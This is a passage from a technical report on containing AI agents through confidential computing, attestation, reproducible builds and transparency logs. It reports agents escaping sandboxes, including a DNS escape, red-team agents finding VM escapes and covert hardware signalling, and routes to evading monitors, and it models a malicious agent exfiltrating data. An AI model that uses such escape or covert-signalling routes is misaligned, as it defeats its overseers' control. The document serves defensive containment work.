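This exit is easy to overlook because the network policy has to permit it and the traffic looks normal. At each step, an agent typically sends the model its instructions, the relevant text it has read and the result of its last action. For the invoice agent, that includes the invoices, which is why C6 is difficult.

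The replies matter as much as the requests, since they determine what the agent does next. A provider that changed the model, or gave it hidden instructions, would change the agent's behaviour without altering the measured software. The sealed environment contains the agent's tools and files, but the agent's decisions come from outside it. The policy enforcer still limits what those decisions can do, which is a good reason to write the policy for the worst model the provider might connect.

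A hosted model, like a package service, may also be able to reach outside sites itself. If it offers web search, a request to the model can make the provider's servers fetch a page that the firm's policy does not list, unless the firm has the feature switched off or the enforcer refuses such requests.

#### Running the model inside

The alternative is to bring the model into the sealed environment. Large models need GPUs, and an ordinary GPU lies outside the processor's TEE, so the invoices and the model would leave protected memory whenever the GPU worked on them. A confidential GPU extends the protection to its own memory. An NVIDIA reference design combines confidential GPUs, TEEs on the main processor, and a small hardened guest system. It uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that wraps each Kubernetes pod in a lightweight confidential VM, so firms don't have to rewrite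 their applications.

If the model runs inside the sealed environment, the invoice text doesn't have to be sent to a model service, and the measurement can cover the model too. The firm can also remove the model service from its list of endpoints, leaving only the accounting service, which improves containment as well as privacy. A compromise is to call a hosted model on confidential GPUs and check its attestation report. This keeps the text private from the operator but leaves the connection open.

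The obstacles are partly commercial. The firm, or a provider acting for it, has to pay for GPUs that may sit idle between batches of invoices, whereas an API spreads that cost over many customers. The model's owner also has to let encrypted weights leave its own machines. NVIDIA notes that firms that must keep their work on their own premises often have to build their own model or use an open-source one. Fortanix (2026), a security company, claims that its product lets customers run frontier laboratories' proprietary models on their own premises, even without an internet connection. However, the claim comes from a press release, and the supporters it names include NVIDIA, Intel and the speech company ElevenLabs but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A firm that wants the model inside the sealed environment should probably plan on an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download.

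A GPU also complicates the boundary, and Nitro Sandboxes rule it out. Airlock's guarantees depend on the agent's VM having only two devices, so a builder who attached a GPU would have to show that the agent couldn't use it as a third way out. AgenTEE, an earlier system built by several of Airlock's designers, puts the agent's runtime, the model and any third-party components in separate confidential VMs, each with its own attestation, but it doesn't account for a malicious agent. Putting AgenTEE's model VM behind Airlock's enforcer seems the obvious way to combine the two. The agent could then reach the model only through requests that the enforcer had checked.

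### How laboratories and agencies contain their own agents

The organisations that had trouble with agents in the summer of 2026 have since described what they changed. In August, OpenAI said it now requires stronger sandboxes for workloads that run model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It arranged its network controls so that a single compromised workload or supporting service doesn't by itself open a path to the internet. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. The first two measures follow the same reasoning as Airlock's second VM, which is that an agent should have to defeat two separate barriers to escape.

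The bigger change was removing internet access. In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's most advanced models now train offline. They still have browsers and coding tools, but in a closed environment where only authorised agents may communicate with one another. The live web is replaced by what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a stored and indexed copy in which the models can learn to browse and search without accessing real websites.

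OpenAI then used its strongest hacking models to run teams of agents that tried to break out of its research environments. According to the company's summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, escapes from virtual machines, and ways to signal to each other through shared hardware. They found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

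That last sentence is narrower than it may seem, because it does not rule out routes that were difficult or that would have set off an alarm. It is still a fairly good result, given that OpenAI's best models were attacking defences that OpenAI had just rebuilt. The company says it used the findings to strengthen those defences and to help fix open-source software. The escapes from virtual machines are further evidence against relying on one boundary. The hardware signalling is a problem for every design in this section, because a policy enforcer checks file and network requests, not messages that two agents pass through a shared processor. Keeping agents on separate machines would help, but it would cost more.

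OpenAI has set aside computing power to continue such attacks. It has also made them part of its safety cases, the written arguments it uses to decide whether training and testing can go ahead.

An offline world lacks the physical separation from the internet that defines an air gap. The DNS escape in September was from OpenAI's offline world, and the company then paused its frontier training until 1 October to strengthen containment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that an air gap would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* on the technology site Lowyat.NET. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI said that sandboxing is harder than outsiders suppose but tractable.

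At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, agents had used internet access that it had given them on purpose. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it made, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, before resuming most of its testing around 1 October. It tightened the controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments. The third change may be the most useful, because tests that don't need the internet can run without it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials, which reduces what an agent could do with any access it obtained.

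None of this necessarily applies to the agent a customer is paying for. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company's account of the October changes, says that these research settings differ from those in which customers use its released models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, covers containment in sandboxes under research, and its heading for external deployment is protection against misuse and misalignment. An invoice agent also couldn't do its job in a stored copy of the web, because the accounts it reconciles are live. Its builder can close almost every exit, but has to leave the one to the accounting service open and put the enforcer there.

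## Producing and checking an attestation

Before the invoice firm hands anything over, it wants evidence that the provider is running the agreed enforcer, with the agreed rules. The hardware can supply that evidence in a short exchange:

1. The firm's verifier sends a nonce to the software inside the sealed environment.
2. That software creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public, and keeps the private key in protected memory.
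3. The software passes the nonce and the public key to the platform, which puts them in an attestation report with the measurements and signs it.
4. The verifier tests the report.
5. If the report passes, the firm encrypts its invoices, or the key that unlocks them, with that public key and sends the result.

The host carries all these messages, so the report needs to contain the public key. Otherwise a dishonest host could show the verifier a genuine report from a genuine VM and keep the firm's reply for itself. With the key in the report, the host can't decrypt the reply. It also can't insert its own public key, because that would invalidate the signature.

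The makers provide for step 3 in different ways. AMD's report has a 64-byte field for data the caller chooses, which could be a unique message or a public key, according to *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV* (Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos, 2023). Software that needs to include both can hash them together and supply the hash, which the verifier then recomputes. Intel's September 2025 specification for Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) has a similar field, which typically holds a public key. AWS's Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines attached to a customer's cloud server, have three optional fields, for the nonce, the public key and other data. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* leaves the enclave and the checking service to agree on how to use them.

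### Testing the report

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) has the relying party check for a valid signature under the chip manufacturer's certificates, a measurement that matches a trusted reference, and a fresh nonce. A working verifier needs a few more checks, and the makers' examples leave some important ones to the customer.

Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos's worked example for AMD begins with the certificate chain. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the individual chip's key. The verifier should get the root certificate directly from AMD. The other certificates can come from anywhere, even the untrusted host, because a forged one would fail the signature check. The verifier then compares the firmware versions and chip identity in the report with those in the chip's certificate, and finally checks the report's signature.

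The example doesn't compare the measurement with a reference value, so a customer who stopped there would know that a genuine AMD chip had signed the report, but almost nothing about the software. AMD's slides on attestation include that comparison and a policy that the customer writes.

The firmware test also needs a minimum version. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the chip derives its signing key from an internal secret and its firmware version numbers, so different versions sign with different keys. If the version numbers in the report and the certificate match, the verifier can trust them, but the firmware may still be old and have known flaws.

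The verifier should also check whether the manufacturer has revoked a certificate, for example because somebody extracted the chip's key. AWS instead tells verifiers to turn off revocation-list checks, and it gives each Nitro Enclaves certificate a lifetime of only three hours. The short lifetime presumably serves much the same purpose as revocation. Because the certificate will have expired by the next day, an auditor who examines a stored document has to check the certificate against the time recorded in the document.

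AWS, AMD and Intel all offer a debug mode for developers, which a verifier should refuse in production. On Intel's platform, debug mode lets the host read and write the VM's private memory, even if the VM's measurement is correct. AMD's report includes the guest's policy, in which one bit permits debugging. In AWS's debug mode, every measurement is all zeros.

### Extending a measurement

To let a verifier compare a whole stack of software with one reference value, the platform needs to combine many components into one short value, and it does this by extending a measurement:

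> M(i+1) = H(M(i) || H(component))

M(i) is the measurement so far, H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. AWS and Intel use SHA-384, a hash function with a 48-byte output.

AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* includes a one-step version. To measure the access role assigned to the enclave's parent server, it starts with 48 zero bytes, writes the role's name after them, and hashes the result. (It appends the name itself, where the formula appends the name's hash.)

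A toy hash makes longer chains easy to follow. A computer stores any file as a long number, so let H be the remainder when that number is divided by 97. Suppose the firmware, kernel, policy enforcer and policy file have the remainders 31, 08, 77 and 52, and the measurement starts at 00:

| Component | Its hash | Old measurement and hash, joined | New measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 31 | 0031 | 31 |
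| Kernel | 08 | 3108 | 04 |
| Policy enforcer | 77 | 0477 | 89 |
| Policy file | 52 | 8952 | 28 |

For the kernel, 3108 is 32 × 97 plus 4, so the new measurement is 04. The firm records 28 as its reference value. The policy file behind it has three lines:

> allow the accounting service
>
> allow the model service
>
> deny everything else

Suppose someone at the provider changes the last line to "allow everything else", perhaps to fix an urgent fault, and the altered file's hash is 19. The first three steps give the same results as before, but the last step joins 89 and 19 to make 8919, which leaves a remainder of 92. This doesn't match the verifier's expected value of 28, so the firm withholds its key and the agent gets no access to the invoices.

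The verifier can tell from the final value that something changed, but not what. If the environment also sends the four component hashes, the verifier can recompute the chain and see that only the policy file differs. The final value also depends on load order, so loading the policy before the enforcer would give 75 even with all four files unchanged.

Software can extend a measurement but can't set it directly. In the toy example, an attacker could get around this by loading one more file after the bad policy has produced 92. A file with the hash 43 would bring the measurement back to 28, and it's easy to make a file with a given remainder. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a file that produces a chosen measurement with SHA-384.

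The chain also depends on each stage measuring the next one before using it, which a better hash doesn't ensure. If the enforcer accepts a new policy at noon without extending the measurement, the value stays at 28 and the firm's verifier doesn't detect the change. A reviewer should therefore look for every way to change the policy while the enforcer is running, and check that each one either extends the measurement or fails.

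### What each platform measures

| Platform | What it measures | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave image, its kernel and its application; the parent server's identity and access role; the certificate that signed the image | AWS: the Nitro Hypervisor produces the document, and AWS's certificate authority backs the signature |
| Intel TDX | The VM's initial contents and configuration; the TDX module; whatever the guest adds to four run-time registers | An Intel enclave on the same platform, with a certified key |
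| AMD SEV-SNP | The VM's initial state, including firmware and memory pages; the report also gives the guest policy, firmware versions and chip identity | The chip's security processor, with a key specific to the chip and its firmware versions |
| Arm CCA | The VM's initial state; whatever the guest adds to run-time registers; the Realm Management Monitor | The Realm Management Monitor issues the token, which relies on the platform's root of trust |
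| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | The GPU supplies evidence of its own, next to the report from the processor's TEE | NVIDIA's reference architecture doesn't name the signing key |

The last row has little detail because NVIDIA's description of the architecture covers the release of a model's key after attestation but doesn't list what the GPU measures. A firm that plans to run its model on confidential GPUs should get a list of those measurements before it relies on a successful check.

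Intel's TDX module first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. The Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program running in its own TEE, then checks the report and signs a version that outsiders can verify. The verifier therefore relies on both this enclave and the TDX module that measured the VM.

The run-time registers on Intel's and Arm's platforms suit the invoice firm because its policy file may arrive after the VM has started. AMD's measurement covers only the initial state, so the builder can either put the policy in the initial image or have the enforcer put the policy's hash in the report's 64 free bytes. On Nitro, packing the policy into the enclave image is simplest.

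The measurement doesn't cover everything. On AMD machines, the hypervisor gives the guest a page that describes the processor's features, and the measurement leaves out that page's contents. The processor's firmware checks them against its own rules, but according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the customer gets no assurance unless the guest's kernel uses the checked values at every stage of startup. NitroTPM, AWS's attestation feature for ordinary cloud servers, has two registers that would normally measure the earliest startup code. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that both registers always hold constant values because AWS controls that code and wants to update it freely. Customers therefore can't detect changes to that code and have to trust AWS.

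### Attesting connections as well as code

Even a perfect measurement of the enforcer's VM wouldn't show the firm whether the agent's VM had another way to send data out. Airlock fills this gap with MICA, which extends Arm's firmware. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's TEEs attest the code and configuration a VM starts with, but not the channels its data may later leave through. The customer therefore has to trust all the code that can touch those channels, which is hard when that code is an agent that writes programs as it runs.

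Under MICA, each VM starts normally, with the host's help, and then uploads a policy to the Realm Management Monitor. The policy identifies the VM's peers, optionally by their measurements, and lists all the memory the VM may share with them or with the host. An agent could also hide data in the handovers of control from the VM to the host, so the policy can allow each kind of handover, scrub the information in it or block it. MICA blocks any kind the policy doesn't cover.

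The monitor freezes the VM's memory layout and cuts off any memory shared with the host that the policy doesn't list. It then follows the channels from VM to VM and compares the policies at both ends. If the policies conflict, it shuts down the VM that uploaded the new policy. If they agree, it opens the channels and adds a hash of the policy to a run-time register, after which nobody can change the policy.

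In Airlock, the two VMs' policies identify each other by initial measurement. From the enforcer's attestation token, as Abdollahi and colleagues explain, a verifier can check four things:

- which software the enforcer's VM started with
- which agent VM it is paired with
- that nobody else can reach the memory the two VMs share
- that the agent's VM shares no memory with the host.

The list of permitted websites isn't among them, because the user supplies it later. Airlock ties the list to the token through the enforcer's log, so the invoice firm would need both the token and the log to support C2.

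MICA can also attest a group of VMs in a single signed report. The report contains each VM's ordinary attestation, its policy, the state of its channels, and the verifier's nonce. Separate reports on the same VMs would show that each was genuine, but not how they were connected. Restarting a VM or restoring it from a snapshot invalidates the group, so the verifier has to start again.

The firm still has to read the policies, because a group report can be valid even when the policies are loose. A policy can admit unnamed peers, with or without a limit on their number, and can let a named peer keep channels that the policy doesn't list. A gateway that serves many agents needs this flexibility. But if the policy of the agent's own VM admits unnamed peers, the enforcer may not be the agent's only contact. Al Sadi and colleagues also translate the policies into Alloy, a tool for checking logical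 models. An auditor could use it to search for a path from the agent to the host before anyone starts a machine.

The prototype takes about 1.5 seconds to upload and check a policy and adds 2 to 4% to VM startup time. Group attestation takes 246 milliseconds for two VMs and 598 milliseconds for three. These delays would be negligible for an agent that works for several minutes, but group attestation time grows quickly with the size of the group because the prototype rescans its whole table of shared memory for each request. As with Airlock, these figures come from a development board that emulates Arm's hardware.

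Al Sadi and colleagues also tried an arrangement that would help with C6. They put an agent, a local model and a trusted network gateway in three separate VMs, with policies that let the agent reach only the other two. The model has no direct access to the host or the network. They ran this setup in an emulator with a 3 GB memory limit, so the test shows that the policies can express the arrangement but provides little evidence about running a model large enough to be useful.

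### Releasing a key

Attestation-gated key release enforces the check. If the firm encrypts its stored invoices, an environment whose report fails does not receive the key and cannot read them.

AWS's key-management service, which also releases keys to Nitro Sandboxes, checks that the attestation document came from a Nitro enclave. According to AWS's *How Amazon Nitro Enclaves uses Amazon KMS*, it then encrypts its response with the public key in the document. The customer decides which measurements the key's policy requires. If the policy requires only the certificate that signed the enclave image, it doesn't have to change when the software is updated, but whoever holds the signing key can replace the software without asking the customer. If the provider holds that key, the customer should require the measurement of the image itself.

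Attestation can also fail to distinguish between agents that share a confidential machine. Confidential AI, a company that runs a version of Kubernetes on confidential VMs, describes this problem in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. The attestation covers the whole VM as it started, before anyone knew which containers would run there. Two pods on the same VM therefore produce the same attestation, even if their software is entirely different. If the key service relied on that alone, any pod could collect another pod's secrets. To prevent this, the company puts something that identifies the workload into the report's free field. The invoice firm should ask about this if its agent shares a VM with anyone else's.

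#### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard for key release. It is mainly meant to protect a model from the customer who runs it. That protection could remove one of the commercial obstacles to running a proprietary model inside the sealed environment.

The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements and the kind of hardware evidence required. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service both sign it. The exchange follows the five steps above. The machine requests a single-use challenge and returns evidence tied to that challenge and to a new public key. The evidence comes from its processor and, if the manifest requires it, its GPU. The key service checks the certificates, signatures,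 revocation status and freshness, and compares the measurement with the approved list. It then encrypts the model's key to the new public key, so someone who forwarded another machine's evidence couldn't decrypt the model's key.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes a small public demonstration. A program presents an approved measurement and receives the key. When it presents a different measurement, the key service refuses because that measurement isn't on the manifest's list. The invoice firm's changed policy file is a similar case. The key service also keeps its own record of the trusted manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could write a lenient manifest, sign it correctly and send it with the request.

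The demonstration leaves much of the design untested. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains that the key service and the machine requesting the key are both parts of one ordinary Python program. The hardware evidence is synthetic and the key is a placeholder. The demonstration runs no model and skips the encrypted delivery of the key, the step that protects against a dishonest relay.

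The standard also includes 91 test cases at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), and OPAQUE's software passes all of them. The tests cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, the machine's behaviour after it has the key, and models derived from other models. They use synthetic certificates and don't verify GPU signatures. Siddique rightly calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification. Passing is useful evidence that the code follows its own rules, and someone writing a competing version could use the same cases.

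OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs would be much better evidence, but they are the company's own claim. A builder would need to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use.

Under the standard, permission expires, so the machine must renew it at set intervals or stop serving the model and wipe the key. This would let the builder shut down a model on somebody else's premises, if the wiping works. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has left memory. He also points out that if the approved program has a function that exports the weights, a successful attestation doesn't remove it.

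### Errors in checking

An auditor can find most mistakes in a verifier by giving it evidence that it ought to refuse. Some signs to look for:

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| No nonce | The verifier accepts the same report again the next day. |
| A report not bound to the session | The key that receives the data isn't in the report, so a report from another VM also passes. |
| Measurement ignored | A modified image on genuine hardware passes. |
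| Debug mode accepted | A debug VM passes, or the stored reference value for a Nitro enclave is all zeros. |
| GPU evidence skipped | The check still passes after someone removes the GPU's evidence. |
| The provider's verification service trusted | The customer receives a verdict but can't get the report or choose the nonce. |

A developer who gets an enclave working in debug mode can easily copy its measurements, a row of zeros, into the key policy by mistake. The production enclave then fails the check, and any debug enclave passes it, whatever software it contains. Somebody in a hurry may decide that the attestation is broken and switch the check off.

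Skipping the GPU's evidence can also go unnoticed because the rest of the report is genuine. The processor's TEE can pass every test even though the model and the invoices are in the memory of an ordinary GPU.

The firm can't tell from a green tick whether the provider's verification service is working correctly. The provider could have tested last month's report, a report from a different machine, or nothing. Whoever checks on the firm's behalf should choose the nonce and receive the signed report itself.

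## Connecting the measured software to code that someone has reviewed

The invoice firm can treat a measurement that matches its reference value as evidence of containment only if someone knows which code produces that measurement and has read the code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that confidential computing still requires some trust from its users. If nobody has reviewed the code, they are trusting whoever wrote it.

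Few suppliers make such a review possible. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried to trace measurements back to source code for 115 TEE applications from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces and a public list of projects for SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects single programs. They succeeded with ten. Another 88 lacked public source code, something public to compare it with (such as a reference measurement or a finished program), or both. About a quarter of the 115 were academic projects, which have less reason to support this kind of check, but excluding them raises the success rate only to 12%.

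### From source code to a reference value

A reviewer working for the invoice firm would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Obtain the source code and the build recipe, which names the exact compiler, libraries and settings.
2. Rebuild the software on a machine that the provider doesn't control.
3. Compute the measurement of the result and compare it with the one in the attestation report.
4. Review the policy enforcer and its rules.
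5. Sign a statement that this measurement belongs to this reviewed code. The firm's verifier can then use the measurement as a reference value.

The checker rebuilds the software before reviewing its code, because review is slow and would be wasted on code that isn't running. Rebuilding works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone can turn the same source code into an identical binary. The binary must be identical because any difference would change its measurement, even if the software behaved the same way. According to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), the checker needs the full set of build tools, a build environment that always gives the same result, and about as much computing power as the original build used.

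In step 4, the reviewer can concentrate on the rules, any way to change them at run time, and the code behind claims C2 to C5. No reviewer will read the whole Linux kernel underneath, but they can instead confirm that its source is an unmodified official release and check how the builder configured it. The compiler also needs some attention, because a rebuild with a tampered compiler would reproduce the tampering.

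The choice of signer in step 5 matters as much as the review. The firm could require signatures from both the provider and the reviewer, so that neither can approve a build alone. A useful statement would include the hashes of the source, the recipe and the policy, which of the claims C1 to C6 the reviewer examined, and an expiry date.

Wilde and colleagues don't expect every customer to do this work. They suggest that a few skilled people could rebuild the software and publish reference values for everyone else. That seems realistic, because one developer who sells a reproducible product told them that customers think reproducibility is very important until they learn what verifying it involves, and then are satisfied with a checkbox.

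### When the measurements don't match

| Cause of a mismatch | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The compiler writes the date and time into the program. | Set a fixed date in the recipe. |
| The program contains the path of the folder where somebody built it. | Build in a folder with the same path. |
| The recipe fetches whichever version of a library is newest. | Name every dependency by its hash. |
| The build creates a new key or certificate each time. | Supply it after attestation instead. |
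| The chip or server maker supplies signed firmware without source. | None by rebuilding; the reviewer has to treat the firmware as a trusted part. |

Wilde and colleagues ran into most of these problems. They could reproduce CCF, a Microsoft framework for confidential applications, only after its developers told them the path of the build folder. The enclave versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB generate a new certificate in every build, so no two builds can match. The developers of another project, Ternoa, no longer knew all of its dependencies.

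Tools such as Nix, Bazel and Yocto can already help avoid such problems by making developers pin the versions of a build's inputs. Three of the seven commercial projects built with one of these tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that named no main build system. Seven is a small sample, and developers who choose these tools probably care more about reproducibility to begin with, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

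One developer told the researchers that confidential VMs contain too much software for reproducibility to be feasible. The study's results give some reason to doubt this, since AMD's confidential VMs had the best success rate, at four out of 14 commercial projects. Intel's TDX did worse. For the one TDX project the researchers could test, the initial measurement and one run-time register matched the official release, but the other three registers didn't, and nobody has explained why. The invoice firm's policy file might be recorded in one of those registers, so a match on the initial measurement alone wouldn't be enough.

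A firm that rents Nitro Enclaves should also ask how the provider builds the image. According to *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), the pipeline that produces Nitro images and their measurements is generally not reproducible. The paper addresses this by naming every dependency by hash and using build tools designed for reproducibility.

Making builds reproducible takes moderate effort. One development team assigned an employee to it full-time for five or six weeks, and another estimated that reproducibility had taken 5 to 10% of its development effort over the years. Still, only one of the 12 developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed treated it as a priority.

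If the mismatch remains, the reviewer can compare the two binaries file by file and try to explain each difference. A different date in a header is harmless, but an unexplained difference in the enforcer's code is a reason to stop. Otherwise, the reviewer would sign the measurement of the provider's binary and list the differences in the statement. For firmware without source, the reviewer can examine the binary, insist on a minimum version, and add the maker to the list of parties the firm trusts.

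### Evidence about the build itself

A trustworthy record of the original build can partly replace a rebuild. The best-known format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation. SLSA provenance is a document that identifies a finished file by its hash and lists the source, settings and service used to build it. At level 1, the document only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another and block the build steps from accessing its signing key.

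With SLSA, the firm trusts the build service instead of the provider's developers. This helps much more if a different company runs the service than if the provider does. SLSA provenance identifies a file, not a TEE measurement, so somebody still has to compute the measurement from that file.

Attested builds reduce the need to trust the build service. *Kettle* (2026) runs the build in a confidential VM, writes a provenance document, and puts the document's hash in the hardware's attestation report. In the version that *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes, the report certifies that building source code with a given hash, under settings with a given hash, produces a given measurement. This also helps when the provider may not show the source to the customer.

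The builder is also measured software, so the same doubt applies to it. *Attestable Audit* requires its builder to be either open source and reproducible or available as a public binary. Reviewers can then check one builder carefully instead of reproducing every program built with it. But the firm now depends on the hardware in the build machine as well as the hardware that runs the agent. Someone who broke into the build machine's TEE could forge a certificate for any code.

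### Transparency logs

A signed reference value shows that somebody approved a build, but not whether other customers are getting the same one. A transparency log addresses this. It is a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect later changes or deletions.

Most such logs use a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. The log's operator signs and publishes the root.

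The toy hash from the attestation example, the remainder after division by 97, works here too. Suppose a log holds four builds with the hashes 15, 28, 63 and 40, where 28 is the invoice firm's approved build:

| Pair | Joined | New hash |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 28 | 1528 | 73 |
| 63 and 40 | 6340 | 35 |
| 73 and 35 | 7335 | 60 (the root) |

To prove that the log contains the firm's build, the provider sends an inclusion proof of two hashes, 15 and 35. The firm's verifier joins 15 to its own 28 to get 73, then joins 73 to 35 to get 60, which matches the published root. It does not need 63 or 40. With the altered build from the earlier example, whose measurement was 92, the same proof gives 40 and then 58 instead of 60, so the verifier rejects the build.

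The proof has one hash for each level of the tree, and each level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Nineteen levels hold 524,288 entries and 20 hold 1,048,576, so the proof for a log with a million entries has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

The log's operator can also prove that new entries were added without changing or removing old ones. If the next four entries combine to give 22, the new root is the remainder of 6022, which is 8. Anyone who kept the old root, 60, can ask for the 22, combine the two, and check that the result is 8. This confirms that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. With a real hash function, an operator who had replaced an old entry couldn't supply a value that passes this check.

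Suppose the provider makes a special build for the invoice firm alone, perhaps because somebody has forced it to leak that firm's data. If the firm accepts the provider's list of reference values on trust, the provider can add the special build to the firm's copy of the list, and no other customer will notice. If the firm's verifier requires an inclusion proof, the provider must either put the unreviewed build in the public log, where other people will see it, or show the firm a different log with a different root. The firm will discover the different log when it compares roots with another customer or an independent witness.

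A transparency log works only if someone monitors it and compares the roots that different parties see. A build's presence in the log also doesn't show that the build is safe. If each customer's policy is included in the image, every customer has a different measurement, so a build altered for one customer wouldn't stand out. It's better to keep customer settings out of the shared image and attest them separately, for example in a run-time register.

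The IETF is working on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a common format for such records. Someone signs a statement about a piece of software, and a transparency service logs it and returns a receipt. Anyone can later check the statement and the receipt together, without contacting the service. A reviewer's signed reference value would fit this format well. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August 2026 that TRACE, a specification for records of what agents do, anchors those records using SCITT, which was still a draft.

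### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the best-known service that combines attestation with a public log. It handles AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs that need models too large to run on the device. Apple built it to keep users' data private, even from its own staff, rather than to contain agents. But a provider could use the same method to let customers and auditors check its sandbox.

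Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company publishes the measurements of all code that runs on PCC in an append-only log. Each server attests to its software, and a user's device encrypts its request only to the keys of servers whose measurements match a release in the log. If Apple started an unlisted build, devices would refuse to send it anything. The servers have no remote shell and can run only code on a signed list that nobody can change while the server is up, which also stops anyone from compiling new code there. This restriction makes a review of the software more valuable, but it would prevent an agent from compiling its own programs.

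Apple also publishes the software images. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log's consistency, download a release, start it in a virtual machine, and modify or debug it. Apple pays up to $1 million for serious flaws. Outsiders should examine even software that is already in the log, because it can still contain such flaws. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* (2026) reports that a researcher earned $150,000 for a flaw in a start-up check that let him write files with the system's highest privileges.

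Apple releases source code for only certain security-critical components of PCC, under a limited-use licence. An outsider therefore can't rebuild the whole system and has to work from binaries, which takes longer and makes it easier to miss something. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. In principle, a build could handle users' requests for almost three months before any outsider could inspect it.

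In June 2026, Apple began to extend PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, while continuing to run it on its own servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that a customer of any agent service might ask for. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware that PCC uses. The attestation also relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, so a forger would have to defeat both. Apple promises to publish the binaries for the Google deployment as well.

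It is less clear how much of this is in force. Google's Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that the platform meets Apple's security and transparency goals, but Apple said that the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) notes that the companies haven't disclosed which Google regions they use or how much capacity is involved.

PCC has also started to run agents. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Apple revised its security guide on 7 July. The new table of contents, which ConductAtlas reproduces, lists a component that coordinates calls to tools across PCC servers and another that handles longer conversations with tools. It also lists a chapter on properties that Apple can configure while the servers are running. That chapter is especially relevant to containment because a setting that changes what a tool may reach can weaken the sandbox without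 a new build. None of the chapter titles mentions Google Cloud, although Apple has promised a further update later in the year.

Other companies have copied parts of the idea. Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models on Google's own chips. For the first release, an external auditor reviewed the system's design, and Google planned to add further transparency and attestation mechanisms later. Users therefore had to rely on the auditor's opinion of the design and could not check which build was running. Microsoft's confidential inference service is closer to what the invoice firm needs. Bicakci describes it as a model running in an Intel confidential VM, with a publicly verifiable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). If the invoice agent's model service published such a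 list, the firm could detect a swapped model or a hidden change to the system prompt.

### Updates

Each new build has a new measurement, so the old review no longer applies, even if the provider changed only one library. Version numbers are a poor guide to what changed. *Transparency has value*, a blog post by deeglaze, gives the example of a component updated from version 1.0 to 1.1 with no change in its security version number. Without the source code, a customer can't easily tell whether the update matters.

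The firm also has to retire old reference values. Bicakci notes that the strength of attestation evidence depends on how current the list of references is. If the firm forgets to remove a build with a known flaw, the operator can start that build again and pass the check. A log doesn't prevent this because it never deletes entries. The reference values therefore need expiry dates or a separate list of withdrawn builds.

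The most thorough policy is to review every release in full. It suits an enforcer that is small and rarely changes. If the provider ships a new build every week, the reviewer will fall behind, and the firm will have to choose between stopping the agent and running unreviewed code.

Reviewing only the differences takes much less work than reviewing all the source again, and reproducible builds make it possible because the reviewer can be sure that the rest of the source hasn't changed. However, a change that looks harmless may interact badly with old code, and a one-line edit that updates a dependency may bring in thousands of new lines. A full review once a year or so would catch some of what the smaller reviews miss.

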